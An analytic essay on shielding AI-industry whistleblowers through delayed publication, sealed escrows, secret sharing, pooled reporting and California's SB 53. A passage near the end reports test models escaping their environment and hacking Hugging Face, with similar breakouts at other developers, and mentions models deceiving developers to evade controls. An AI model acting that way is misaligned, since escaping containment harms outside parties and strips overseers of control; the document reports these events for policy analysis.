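In many industries, a delay of a few months does limited damage. In Beri and Baker's 30 cases, 80% of the wrongdoing was ongoing. Where the researchers could date its end, it had lasted a median of three years. A fraud that lasts that long will usually still be going on when the next quarterly batch is released. At least two-thirds of the whistleblowers made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but some took longer.

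AI models change much faster. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* gives the earliest date Anthropic might withdraw each current model, which is a year after its launch. Those dates imply that it released new versions of Claude Opus on 5 February, 16 April, 28 May, 24 July and 22 September 2026, an average of 57 days apart. According to *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models* (Rojas, 2026), OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. In *平均6天一个新旗舰！大模型更新快到人类跟不上了* (2026), the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 counted 14 flagship models from the two companies between New Year and 22 September, or one every 19 days.

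Suppose Heron's successor comes out 57 days after Heron, and an employee reports the failed evaluation on the day Heron launches. If the intake body publishes quarterly, there is a 37% chance that the successor will come out before the report. If it instead waits for four more reports, and these arrive once a month on average, the chance is 88%.

A late report can still lead to a repair, because a new version may have the same weak safeguard as the old one, and developers don't withdraw a model when they replace it. Anthropic, for example, will retire Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, only in January 2027. But many users will have moved on by the time a late report arrives. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports a half-life of six weeks for an AI model, based on data from the software company Vercel. If that means a model loses half its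 traffic every six weeks, the traffic falls to about a quarter after twelve. Vercel's customers build software and may switch faster than other people.

Evidence can also disappear. If engineers retrain Heron in June, an outside tester can't reproduce in July what the company's testers found in March, and managers can truthfully say that the current version passes. Anthropic acknowledges that researchers lose access to models it has retired, though it has committed to preserving the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Other records may not last as long. A company that routinely deletes old access logs makes an old report safer for its author, but it may also delete the messages that prove her claim.

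At worst, delaying a report can allow harm that nobody can undo. The board could have stopped Heron's launch beforehand, but afterwards it can only strengthen the safeguards. If the company has published the weights for anyone to download, the board can't do much even about the safeguards.

The report is also most dangerous to its author before the launch. Until then, only insiders can use Heron, so only they could know that light jailbreaking defeats its safeguards. After the launch, any customer could discover this, so a warning about it might not come from an employee. The quickest way to protect the author is to hold the report until after the launch, but by then it can't prevent the launch, which is her aim.

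Delay is therefore reasonable for reports about lasting problems, such as an understaffed safety team or testing periods that keep getting shorter, but not for a report about a dangerous model that the company is going to launch next week.

### A short warning now, the full account later

An intake body can try to avoid that choice by releasing a report in two stages, much as NASA sends out an urgent alert long before the edited report reaches its database. In the Heron case, it could immediately ask regulators and outside testers to check whether new models' safeguards block requests for help with cyberattacks. It could then release the account of the failed evaluation and the managers' decision in a later batch.

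This works well when the people who receive the warning can find the problem themselves. A tester with access to Heron doesn't need to know that anyone at the company complained. If the tester finds the weakness, the company has to deal with an independent result, and the employee's account may not need to be disclosed until much later.

But the early warning can undo the benefit of delaying the full account. Suppose the warning mentions the head of product's remark and appears on Wednesday, the day after the meeting. The full account comes out three months later, when 60 people have heard the remark. If the employer connects the account to the warning, it knows that the author had heard the remark by Wednesday, when only six people had. The warning should contain only facts that many people already know on the day it appears, and the later account shouldn't refer to the warning.

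A warning vague enough to meet that condition may not prompt any action. Regulators can't test every new model for every danger whenever they receive a general warning, and outside testers may not get access before the launch. If the warning names the company, managers also get three months to prepare their answer or alter the records.

Some complaints can't be turned into a useful general warning. If the head of product lied to the board about the result, an outside tester would have nothing to find. An intake body could warn the board that some managers may be giving it false information, but the board would then ask which managers, and about what.

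### Waiting until the reporter has left

Some employees wait to speak out until they have left the company and can no longer be dismissed. AIWI lists six signatories of the Right to Warn letter alongside its organizer, Daniel Kokotajlo, and five of the six were former employees of OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Jack Poulson spent about a month asking questions inside Google about Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China, and then resigned. His later campaign helped end the project.

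A former employee may still have a lot to lose. When he left OpenAI, Kokotajlo refused to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, risking about $2 million in shares, 85% of his family's net worth. According to a forum post cited by AIWI, similar agreements had bound more than 500 former OpenAI employees for life. A future employer may also hold a report against the person who made it. Lukasz Krupski, who reported safety problems at Tesla, won two legal cases and about £10,000 in compensation, but according to AIWI he remains unemployed.

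Leaving a job does little to hide who wrote a report, and may make it more obvious. Suppose three of the forty people who knew about Heron's evaluation have left, and managers think someone who has left is ten times as likely to talk as someone who has stayed. Each person who left then has about a 15% chance of being the author, and each person who stayed has about a 1.5% chance. If only one person has left, her chance is about 20%, so she would be harder to identify if she waited until others had left too.

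By then she can no longer look anything up. She may not know whether the company has fixed the safeguard, and she can't answer an investigator's question about the current model. An employee who expects to leave can avoid part of this problem by giving the intake body a full account while she still works there and asking it not to publish anything until she has gone. The delay then depends on her notice period and her next job, which are unrelated to when the company plans to launch its next model.

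## Holding a report until someone else reports the same thing

An employee can also ask an intake body to hold her report until a colleague reports the same problem. This suits people who would speak up as one of two or three but not alone. The wait depends on when, or whether, a colleague reports, so it could last a week or continue indefinitely.

Ayres and Unkovic (2012), in *Information Escrows*, worked out how this could be done for complaints of sexual harassment at universities, and suggested it for whistleblowers too. An information escrow keeps a report sealed until some condition holds, usually that a matching report has arrived. One of the nine testers who saw Heron's score might use it like this:

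1. She writes down what she knows, and the escrow dates her report and seals it.
2. The escrow compares her report with all the others it receives.
3. If it finds a match, it tells both people and asks whether they want to go ahead.
4. If both agree, it sends the two reports on together.

### The fear of being first

Ayres and Unkovic compare people in this position to hungry penguins at the edge of an ice floe. There is food in the water but perhaps also a killer whale, so each penguin waits for another to dive first and none eats. A lone accuser is easier to punish and easier to dismiss as a crank. She may also doubt her judgment. A tester might find Heron's score alarming but wonder whether managers know of a safeguard she hasn't seen. Learning that a colleague was alarmed too would help her.

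People who do speak up can also fail to find each other. In Columbia Journalism Review's *Whisper Networking* (2025), the whistleblower lawyer Jennifer Gibson recalls three insiders at Meta who each knew part of a story about how the company moderated posts on the war in Gaza. Each was working with a different journalist or civil society group, and the story never came out.

### The Psst Safe

Gibson later co-founded Psst, a nonprofit that opened an online escrow for technology and government staff, called the Safe, in January 2025. Depositors can keep a report sealed unless it matches another, send it to Psst's lawyers at once, or save it privately with a date stamp in case they want to use it later.

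A depositor can tag her report with the name of the organization, the department and the type of concern. Psst's lawyers compare the tags by hand. If two reports seem to match, a lawyer decrypts both to check, then contacts each depositor to discuss their legal options. Neither depositor learns who the other is or what the other wrote. According to TIME, if both consent, Psst can put them in touch and they might start a lawsuit together. AIWI's *Psst*, a directory entry, adds that depositors can stay anonymous throughout and that the Safe accepts concerns about legal conduct, which includes much of the worrying conduct in AI.

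The encryption protects a sealed report from outsiders but not from Psst, because a lawyer there has the key. TIME points out that an adversary could sue to get it. Legal privilege should protect the reports in court, but it won't stop someone who ignores the law.

The latest published figures on Psst appear to be in GIJN's *New Tools to Reduce the Risks for Whistleblowers*, an article from a network of investigative journalists. In its first year, Psst received roughly 100 requests for support, and 55 people used the Safe. Gibson said that matching had found at least one employee whose concerns resembled a colleague's, but that most people wanted to speak to a lawyer right away. If that was true of the 55, at most 27 reports were waiting for a match, spread across the technology industry and government. These results show that insiders want free legal advice, but they provide very little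 evidence of how well matching works.

### Proving employment without giving a name

If depositors are anonymous, Psst needs a way to tell employees from outsiders. Trapp's *Selfhood in the Shadows* describes how Harvard's Applied Social Media Lab worked with Psst on this in 2025. One of the lab's prototypes generates a random shopping list, which the employee emails from her work address to her private one. The company's mail server automatically adds a cryptographic signature to the message. When she uploads the signed message, the tool can confirm that it came from the company and that she is the person who received that list.

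Another prototype checks that the person reporting is using the company's network, while making her connection look like a visit to an ordinary website. A third proves that a site such as LinkedIn has verified her work email address. Former employees can also use this one if they verified their address before leaving.

None of these methods is perfect. Visitors and contractors may also use a company's network. The lab has published its code, so an employer might be able to learn what the shopping lists look like and search its outgoing mail for them.

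The lab's other task was to automate matching so that nobody has to see a report before it is matched. Its Rendezvous Protocol, also a prototype, encrypts each report, splits it into fragments and stores them on servers run by different organizations. The servers release the fragments to Psst only when enough reports about the same company have the same issue tag, such as "AI safety", an example the Applied Social Media Lab uses. In 2026, Psst's *About US* was still advertising for an engineer to build the next version of the Safe.

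### How likely a match is

If *n* people know about a problem and each deposits a report with probability *p*, independently of the others, then someone who has deposited finds a match with probability

P(match) = 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*n* − 1)

With *p* at 10%, the results are:

| People who know | Depositor finds one match | Depositor finds two matches | Exactly one person deposits, so nothing comes out |
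|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 6 (the launch meeting) | 41% | 8% | 35% |
| 9 (the testers) | 57% | 19% | 39% |
| 40 (recipients of the summary) | 98% | 91% | 7% |

If only one person knows a fact, no second report will match theirs. This is a serious limitation in AI. *Nonprofit connects tech whistleblowers to improve AI oversight* (Jones, 2025) reports that companies increasingly split up information so that no employee sees the whole picture. An escrow can partly get around this by matching reports by subject instead of by exact fact. It could then pair a tester who knows Heron's score with someone who heard the head of product's remark.

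The 10% is a guess and is probably too high. If each person has a 1% chance of depositing a report, the chance of a match is 5% among six people and 32% among forty. People also may not decide independently. A launch that upsets the whole team could prompt several reports, but everyone might assume that someone else has already made one.

Ayres and Unkovic simulated harassment complaints, using informal guesses from professors and students. About 74% of sealed complaints never found a match when the escrow required two complaints, and 97% never did when it required three. They assumed that 10% of victims would complain openly without an escrow, and adding one raised the chance that a harasser would face an investigation from 27% to 31%. But when they assumed that 70% would complain openly, the escrow slightly lowered that chance, from 94.6% to 93.8%, because some victims who would have complained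 openly sealed their complaints instead.

An escrow for AI staff could do the same kind of harm if it attracts people who would otherwise have gone to a regulator. Half or more of Psst's users seem to have wanted a lawyer immediately, which is somewhat reassuring.

Callisto, the escrow for sexual assault reports on which Psst loosely modeled the Safe, has a longer record. *Finding Safety in Numbers with Secure Allegation Escrows* (Arun, Kate and colleagues, 2018) reports that by 2018, 13 universities with more than 100,000 students were using it. Survivors who visited their university's Callisto site were five times as likely to report an assault as those who didn't, and the average time before a student reported fell from 11 months to 4. People who visit such a site are probably more inclined to report already, which would explain part of the difference. Neither figure measures how often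 Callisto matched one report with another.

Callisto can also find matches more easily than a system for staff safety reports. Each time a man assaults another student, one more person could report him, so an earlier report gets another chance to match. A failed evaluation happens once, and the number of people who saw the result may hardly grow.

### When the sealed report is urgent

Suppose a tester deposits her report on the day Heron launches, and each of the other people who know about the problem has a 10% chance of depositing one, at a random time over the next year. The chance of a match before Heron's successor comes out 57 days later is 46% if forty people know and 8% if six do. Until there is a match, the only warning about a dangerous model may sit unread in the escrow.

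Ayres and Unkovic would let a depositor turn her sealed report into an ordinary one at any time. This helps if she becomes willing to report alone, but she used the escrow because she wasn't. A deadline might work better. For example, she could ask for a lawyer to call her a week before the planned launch, whether or not anyone else has come forward. The Safe's three options don't include this, so someone with an urgent concern should choose to speak to a lawyer at once.

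A tester who puts her report in escrow, instead of simply putting off a decision, has a dated account written while the events were fresh. If the company later fires her, it will find it harder to argue that she invented the problem out of spite.

### Matching reports that nobody can read

Arun and colleagues designed an escrow that doesn't depend on any one organization keeping its promises. Several independent organizations run it together, and it works roughly as follows:

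1. An employee registers in advance with proof of her identity and receives a fixed number of one-time passes.
2. To file a report, she uses a pass over an anonymous connection. Her software splits the report and her identity into pieces and gives one piece of each to every organization.
3. The organizations jointly compute a code from the pieces that describe whom the report is about. The same accused always produces the same code, so they can find matches without seeing the name.
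4. When enough reports match, a majority of the organizations combine their pieces and send the reports, with the reporters' names, to an authority chosen beforehand.

The splitting uses a technique called secret sharing. With five organizations, for example, the software can hide a secret number as the height where a parabola crosses the vertical axis, then give each organization a different point on the curve. Any three organizations can combine their points to work out the parabola, and therefore the number. Two organizations that conspire learn nothing about the number, because every possible value fits some parabola through their two points.

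Each reporter also chooses how many matching reports, counting her own, must open together before hers can open. If three people choose two, three and five, nothing opens. If a fourth person then chooses three, the reports that needed two, three and three open together, and the one that needed five stays sealed.

Arun and colleagues suggest that someone accusing an employer might want at least 50 fellow accusers, since having one or two may be hardly better than being alone. But only 40 people knew that Heron had exceeded its limit, so a report about that with a threshold of 50 could never open. Ayres and Unkovic found that a threshold of two usually worked best in their simulations, which seems right for small groups of AI staff.

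The design also tries to hide when someone reported. If a company asks everyone to register when they join, nobody looks suspicious later for having registered. The organizations also file dummy reports at random times, and an observer can't tell these from real ones. Unlike invented reports in a published batch, the dummy reports do no harm, because nobody opens them.

Arun and colleagues built a prototype and found it fast enough for normal use. To get that speed, they let the organizations sometimes see that two sealed reports match before either can be opened. A larger problem for safety reports is that the computers compare codes rather than meaning. If one employee writes "Heron" and another uses the model's internal code name, the codes differ and the computers won't match the reports. And because the reports are sealed, nobody can notice an urgent warning among them.

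### Planted reports

An employer that wants to know whether anyone has complained can ask a loyal employee to deposit a fake report. If she is notified of a match, the employer learns that at least one genuine report exists and roughly what it is about. If she hears nothing, there is probably no such report yet. As with batches, accepting reports only from verified employees doesn't prevent this.

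Under Psst's terms, the bait report would not reveal the other depositor's name or what she wrote. But if the two depositors agreed to talk, the genuine reporter could end up explaining her report to someone working for her managers.

Both groups of researchers want to make planting reports risky. In Arun and colleagues' system, the authority receives the real name of everyone whose report opens, including anyone who filed a fake report. Choosing a very high threshold doesn't avoid this, because a planted report can detect only reports that would open along with it. Ayres and Unkovic would forward matched reports automatically, without asking for consent again, and would stop people from withdrawing a report for a year or two. Someone who filed a report only to get information would then have to stand behind a formal complaint.

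These measures are weaker against an employer than against a lone troublemaker. Managers could ask any of the forty people who received the Heron summary to deposit an accurate account of the failed evaluation. No lawyer could prove that the account was bait, and its author would have little to fear from the managers who requested it.

Automatic forwarding also takes away the genuine reporter's last chance to back out. Psst's practice of asking for consent seems better for her, especially if the lawyer contacts one person at a time. If the first person declines, the second never has to learn there was a match. Calling the earlier depositor first makes sense because an employer will usually plant a report only after it becomes suspicious.

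### Tags that match too much or too little

Callisto can match reports by asking for something that identifies the attacker, such as a phone number or social media handle (Dissent, 2022, *Can a new form of cryptography solve the internet's privacy problem?*). A safety problem has no such identifier, so an escrow for safety reports has to rely on broader tags.

Suppose an AI developer's staff deposit 12 reports in a year, and each report falls at random under one of four equally likely issue tags. Any one report then has a 96% chance of sharing its tag with at least one other, even if all 12 describe different problems. A warning about Heron and a complaint about a chatbot's advice to teenagers could both come under "AI safety". Psst's lawyers would notice the difference only after decrypting and reading two reports that should have stayed sealed.

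Narrower tags can instead fail to match reports about the same problem. A tester might file the failed evaluation under "AI safety" while someone at the launch meeting files the managers' conduct under "fraud". The department tag could also separate the reports. A lawyer who reviews the tags by hand may spot the connection, which is a good reason not to automate matching completely.

Two reports can also be about the same thing but differ in seriousness. Ayres and Unkovic give the example of one student who says that a professor demanded sex in return for grades and another who says that he told inappropriate jokes in lectures. If the escrow treats these as a match, the first student has little more support than she would have had without it. Likewise, a colleague's report that the testing was rushed would add little support to an employee's allegation that managers lied to the board.

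### What a match gives away

A second reporter can make the first easier to identify. If two of the six people at the launch meeting report the same remark, and the employer learns that there were two reporters, each of the six has a 33% chance of being one of them, compared with 17% if there were only one. The employer can also look for likely pairs, such as two friends or two people who objected in the same email thread.

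The result is different when the two people contribute different facts. If one report contained both Heron's score and the remark, each of the two testers at the meeting would have a 50% chance of being its author. If the employer instead knows that one person supplied the score and another the remark, there are 13 suspects. Each of the two testers at the meeting then has a 25% chance of being one of the reporters, each of the other four people there has a 17% chance, and each of the other seven testers has a 12% chance.

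An intake body should therefore consider whether to reveal how many people reported. If the facts come from different groups, revealing the number protects anyone who belongs to both. If they come from the same small group, revealing it doubles the suspicion on each member, but withholding it keeps the recipient from learning that a second person backs the claim.

### How much a second account is worth

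A second account can make a claim much more believable. Suppose a board member thinks a claim about Heron is as likely to be true as false, and thinks an employee is ten times as likely to report it if it is true as if it is false. One report raises the probability that the claim is true from 50% to 91%, and a second, independent report raises it to 99%.

Escrow makes it more plausible that matching reports are independent. When a second accuser comes forward after a news story, she may have copied details from it or reinterpreted her own memories in light of it. Someone who deposits a sealed report doesn't know whether anyone else has, or what they wrote. Two reporters could still collude, and Ayres and Unkovic concede that this may be harder to detect than with open complaints.

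They also worry that authorities who get used to matched complaints will take single ones less seriously. That would be bad in AI, where one researcher may be the only person who understands a particular flaw.

Two honest people who have never discussed the matter may still be relying on the same source. If the Heron summary contained a mistake, two reports from its forty recipients would both repeat it, and the second would add almost no evidence. A tester and someone from the launch meeting would have different sources, but fewer people could provide that kind of match. A lawyer who has two matching reports should ask each person how they know, and put more weight on the match if they learned it from different sources.

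## Pooling reports from several AI developers

Editing and delaying a report mostly hide the reporter among her own colleagues, and at an AI developer only forty of them may have known what she knew. An intake body that receives reports about several developers can increase the number of people who could have written one by leaving out the company's name. If the report could be about any of five developers, the reporter could work at any of the five.

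### When the extra suspects help

Suppose a model at each of five developers exceeded its limit in a cyberattack evaluation, and forty people at each developer saw the result. A report that fits all five developers equally well has 200 possible authors instead of 40. The observer's uncertainty about the author rises from 5.3 bits to 7.6, and each person's chance of being the author falls from 2.5% to 0.5%.

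Often, though, the text favors one company. It may use a job title that only one developer has, or mention an unusual testing step. If the observer is 90% sure of the company, the uncertainty is

H = 0.47 + 0.9 × log₂ 40 + 0.1 × log₂ 160 ≈ 6.0 bits

The 0.47 term measures the observer's uncertainty about whether they have the right company, and the other two terms measure their uncertainty about the person. Each of the forty people at the suspected company still has a 2.25% chance of being the author, only slightly less than without pooling, even though six bits corresponds to an effective size of 64 rather than 40.

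| How sure the observer is of the company | Effective size | Chance for each of the forty there | Chance for each of the other 160 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no clue) | 200 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 160 | 1.25% | 0.3% |
| 90% | 64 | 2.25% | 0.06% |
| 100% | 40 | 2.5% | 0% |

The employer may not need a clue in the wording, because it can recognize its own incident. Heron's managers know that Heron exceeded its limit, and they probably don't know whether a rival's model did the same. Suppose they think that each of the other four developers has a probability *q* of having had such an incident, and that every affected developer is equally likely to be the source. The probability they give their own company is then

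P(own) = (1 − (1 − *q*)⁵) / 5*q*

This is 82% when *q* is 10% and 39% when *q* is 50%. Pooling therefore protects people who report problems that managers believe are common at other developers, but does little for someone who reports a problem that managers think only their own company has.

Whether managers think a report is about their own company can change quickly. In late July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, Anthropic and Meta disclosed similar breakouts days later. Before those disclosures, managers at any of the three developers might have assumed that the sentence "a developer's model escaped from its test environment" was about them. Afterwards, the sentence was known to fit at least three companies.

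The sentence has to stay that general because specific figures could identify the company. Mission Local reports that around 1,200 of OpenAI's agents found a message board and 700 of them joined the attack. If an editor had kept either number, readers could have linked the sentence to OpenAI.

Pooling can also reduce suspicion that existed before the report, which editing can't do. The engineer who objected in writing to Heron's launch had a 50% chance of being the author, however vague the report was. If each of the five developers has one such objector and nothing points to a particular company, her chance drops to 10%. If her managers are 90% sure the report is about Heron, it drops only to 45%.

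Pooling also fills batches faster. If six other reports arrive each year, a report has a 61% chance of being alone in its monthly batch. If five developers together supply thirty other reports a year, that chance falls to 8%, and the average wait for four more reports falls from eight months to about seven weeks. An employer can still disregard any report that is plainly about another company.

### Pools in aviation and medicine

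US airlines have pooled safety data since 2007 in Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a program the FAA set up. More than 40 airlines contribute flight-recorder data and reports from their staff. MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centers for the US government, holds and analyzes the data. An airline can compare its own rate of, say, unstable landing approaches with the combined rate, without seeing any other airline's figure.

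That comparison works only if there are enough contributors. In a pool of two, either airline could subtract its own figure from the total to get its rival's. In a pool of three, two airlines would have to share their figures to learn the third's. One very large contributor causes a similar problem, because the total is then close to that airline's figure.

American medicine has many smaller pools. Under a 2005 law, hospitals and other health-care providers can send reports of errors to a Patient Safety Organization, which analyzes them. To keep its federal listing, each organization needs contracts with at least two providers in every two-year period. A pool of two providers allows comparison but is far too small to conceal anyone's identity.

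The protection comes from a separate standard for non-identifiable data. To meet it, an organization can have a statistical expert determine that the risk of a likely recipient identifying a provider or reporter, using the data alone or with other available information, is very small. Or it can remove a list of identifiers, including names and exact dates, as long as it doesn't actually know of a way to identify someone from what is left. Non-identifiable data can then go into a national collection, the Network of Patient Safety Databases.

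The first option is better for AI safety reports because it accounts for what the recipient already knows, and an employer knows a great deal. A list of deletions would have removed Heron's name and the launch date but left in the remark from the launch meeting.

Neither precedent shows that pooling hides staff from their employer, because the airline or hospital usually submits the data itself and has often seen its employee's report already. The pools hide the company's identity from its rivals, its regulator and the public. They also cover events that happen almost everywhere, such as hospital patients falling or getting the wrong dose, whereas managers at an AI developer may believe that their failed evaluation is unique.

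### A numerical rule for small pools

US antitrust agencies once had a rule for a closely related problem. Hospitals wanted to share data on prices and wages, and the agencies worried that they would use the averages to work out what a competitor charged. From the 1990s, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) offered a "safety zone": barring extraordinary circumstances, they would not challenge a survey if it met these conditions:

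1. A third party managed it.
2. The data were more than three months old.
3. At least five providers contributed to each published statistic.
4. No provider accounted for more than 25% of a statistic, by weight.
5. Nobody could work out a particular provider's figures from the results.

AI developers could easily find a third party. The three-month wait is harder to accept, because Anthropic has been releasing a new version of Claude Opus every 57 days on average. A statistic on the summer's breakouts would have failed the third condition if it had covered only the three companies that The Next Web names.

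The 25% limit would exclude a lot of what AI staff have disclosed so far. Of the 16 anonymous disclosures that AIWI counted in a year, six (38%) concerned OpenAI and five (31%) concerned xAI. Even if the other five each concerned a different company, an intake body could publish at most two about OpenAI and two about xAI without breaking the limit, and would have to hold back the other seven about those two companies.

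The Justice Department withdrew the policy in February 2023 and the FTC followed that July. Justice Department officials argued that modern software could extract useful information about competitors even from old, aggregated data. AI safety reports would often not meet the policy's conditions, which the agencies now consider too lax.

Failing this rule is less serious for a reporter than for a hospital, however. A hospital's secret is out once a competitor works out which hospital charged a certain price, but if an employer works out that a report is about Heron, there are still forty people who could have written it. The rule is best used to decide whether to count the other companies' staff among the possible authors. If there are fewer than five developers, or one dominates, an intake body should edit each report as if everyone knew which company it was about.

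### What California's law collects

California is about to test pooling in AI. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law in September 2025 and took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, meaning those that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or have started to. Those with annual revenue above $500 million are "large" and have extra duties. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) creates several streams of reports:

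| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | A critical safety incident | The state's Office of Emergency Services (OES) | 15 days after discovery |
| Frontier developer | A critical safety incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury | An appropriate authority, such as the police | 24 hours after discovery |
| Large frontier developer | A summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally | OES | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule |
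| Member of the public | A critical safety incident | OES | None |
| Covered employee | A catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the authority to deal with it | None |

A catastrophic risk is one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, such as an AI model evading its developer's control.

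Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report anonymously inside the company. They must update the reporter every month and share the reports with their directors and officers at least quarterly, leaving out any director or officer whom the reporter accuses.

The public can't obtain incident reports, internal risk summaries or covered employees' reports through a records request. From 1 January 2027, OES must produce an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, with the information "anonymized and aggregated", and the Attorney General must do the same for covered employees' reports. Both summaries go to the Legislature and the Governor.

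Neither summary had been published by early December 2026. The state's register of agency reports has entries for both, titled *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* and *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*. The most recent copies of the state's pages, made in August, listed due dates up to 2038 and no filings.

The two agencies have different instructions about what to leave out. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* bars the Attorney General from including anything that would compromise a covered employee's confidentiality. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) gives the matching list for Cal OES, which covers developers' trade secrets and cybersecurity, public safety, national security and anything that another law prohibits. That list doesn't mention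 the person who reported. Yet Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page links to a confidential portal for developers and the public, which an employee can use to report an incident that her company has kept quiet.

If the OES summary describes an incident that resembles one a developer had but never reported, the developer will suspect that an insider reported it. OES could avoid this by telling the developer to file a report before OES publishes anything, though the request itself might reveal that someone had complained.

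The act sets no minimum number of developers or reports for a summary, and the first summaries may draw on very few of either. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, by the legal research group LawAI, counted only two publicly known frontier developers in January 2026, xAI and OpenAI, and only OpenAI was large. More have probably crossed the thresholds since, but a summary written then could have identified OpenAI just by using the phrase "a large frontier developer".

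Few incidents qualify, either. In a later commentary, LawAI notes that three of the four kinds of critical safety incident require actual harm, meaning bodily injury or worse. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. A deputy director at OES told a legislative hearing in August that the Hugging Face hack, probably the best-known AI incident of the year, "did not meet the threshold".

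An annual summary also delays publication unevenly. An incident from January might go unpublished for almost a year, by which time the developer could have released six newer models. One from late December could appear within days if OES has already reviewed it. Applying the three-month rule from the old safety zone would move incidents from the last quarter into the following year's summary. That would protect reporters better and do little harm, since nobody will rely on an annual document for an urgent repair.

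### Who counts as a covered employee

California's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as one "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". LawAI thinks this could include a substantial share of a company's staff, because the Labor Code's definition of an incident includes theft of a model's weights if it leads to loss of property. Anyone who works on information security is arguably responsible for preventing such theft. But a court could read the definition as covering only a safety team, or only the team's members who work on catastrophic risks.

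SB 53 doesn't protect contractors, although developers often hire them to test models. The bill covered them until late in the legislative process, and the committee's analysis lists their removal among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. California's general whistleblowing law still protects ordinary employees who report illegal conduct, including violations of SB 53, but SB 53 doesn't protect them when they report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law.

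A narrow definition also makes reporters easier to identify. The Attorney General's summary includes only reports from covered employees, so the employer knows that the author of every entry is one of them. Suppose 25 of the 2,000 staff at Heron's developer are covered. Knowing that the author is covered then gives the employer 6.3 bits of identifying information. If 12 of the 40 people who knew about Heron's result are covered, an entry about that result has 12 possible authors. Pooling reports with those from four similar developers raises the number to 60, but most of that increase only offsets the effect of limiting the summary to covered employees.

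Even pooling reports from the whole industry may not give a reporter many people to hide among. In *Some Thoughts on SB 53*, which commented on an early draft of the bill, the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) guessed that only hundreds or low thousands of people were in a position to make such reports. AIWI meant this as reassurance that complaints would not overwhelm regulators, and it is probably right about that.

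The Attorney General could reduce the problem by publishing one summary that covers every AI safety report the office receives, whether or not the author is a covered employee. The act doesn't require this, but it doesn't obviously forbid it.

Confidentiality may also weaken after a report arrives. Covered employees can use the Attorney General's existing whistleblower hotline, which keeps the caller's identity and the employer's name confidential "during the initial review". The Attorney General must then refer the call to the appropriate authority. Separately, the Attorney General or OES may send covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, other state agencies or the federal government, but must first strongly consider risks to trade secrets, public safety, developers' cybersecurity and national security. Unlike the rule for the Attorney General's summary, this list does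 not include the employee's confidentiality.

### Changes in California, and other governments' schemes

California may soon collect more reports. In *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), issued in September, the State of California asked for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to cover a range of cases in which developers lose control of a model, including recent ones. The resulting recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), would expand incident reporting but are still proposals. The announcement mentions "dozens" of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If developers had to report all of those, a summary could group them by type without any one entry standing out.

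New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027. LawAI says that the three states define a critical safety incident identically, which should make their reports easy to compare. But the same few companies will report to all three, so the combined pool will hardly be larger than California's. One state could also publish details that another had removed. If California published the month of an incident and New York published the type of model, a reader could combine the two, as Sweeney's reader did with the two declassified documents.

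There is no federal equivalent. SB 53 protects covered employees who make reports to "a federal authority", but LawAI points out that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks.

The European Commission's AI Office opened a whistleblower tool in November 2025. People with a professional connection to a company that provides general-purpose AI models can use it to report suspected breaches of the EU's AI Act. They can write in any official EU language and stay anonymous, and the office can ask them questions and update them on progress through an encrypted inbox. EU whistleblower protection covers breaches of the AI Act only from August 2026, so people who used the tool in its first eight months had to rely on anonymity.

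The AI Office's reporting tool collects reports about many developers in one place, but it exists mainly to help the office enforce the law against particular companies. Enforcement does not help conceal the reporter once the office asks a company about a specific model. The tool would become a pool in the sense used here if the office also published what the reports had in common.

### Who should run the pool

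A regulator is the obvious candidate because it can make a company act. The AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines. California's agencies are in a weaker position. LawAI found that OES has no clear power to make companies change their behavior, and that the Attorney General has no clear mandate to step in unless someone has broken the law. It also doubts that either has enough specialized expertise. AIWI had made the same point about the hotline, and suggested bringing in outside groups for technical assessments and offering advice to people unsure how serious their concern is.

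Beri and Baker propose creating a central whistleblower office for the whole AI industry. It would accept anonymous tips through a lawyer or an online platform, have enough staff to sort them, and pay whistleblowers a share of any penalty, perhaps the 10% to 30% that US financial regulators pay. SB 53 caps penalties at $1 million per violation, so a whistleblower would receive at most $300,000 for each one. Daniel Kokotajlo risked about $2 million in shares when he left OpenAI, so rewards of this size would not persuade everyone.

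A better argument for a central office is that in at least 67% of their case histories, someone had already blown the whistle on the organization. An office that keeps companies' names in its own files, even if it never publishes them, can notice when a third person complains about the same developer, while three journalists with one source each cannot.

Staff may trust a nonprofit such as Psst more than a government, particularly if they aren't citizens or think the government is too close to the industry. A nonprofit with good lawyers can also advise people before they commit to anything. But it can't order a company to hand over test records. SB 53 also doesn't protect a covered employee for reporting to a nonprofit, because the act's list of recipients includes neither nonprofits nor journalists. Asking a lawyer at the nonprofit for advice is different from making a report.

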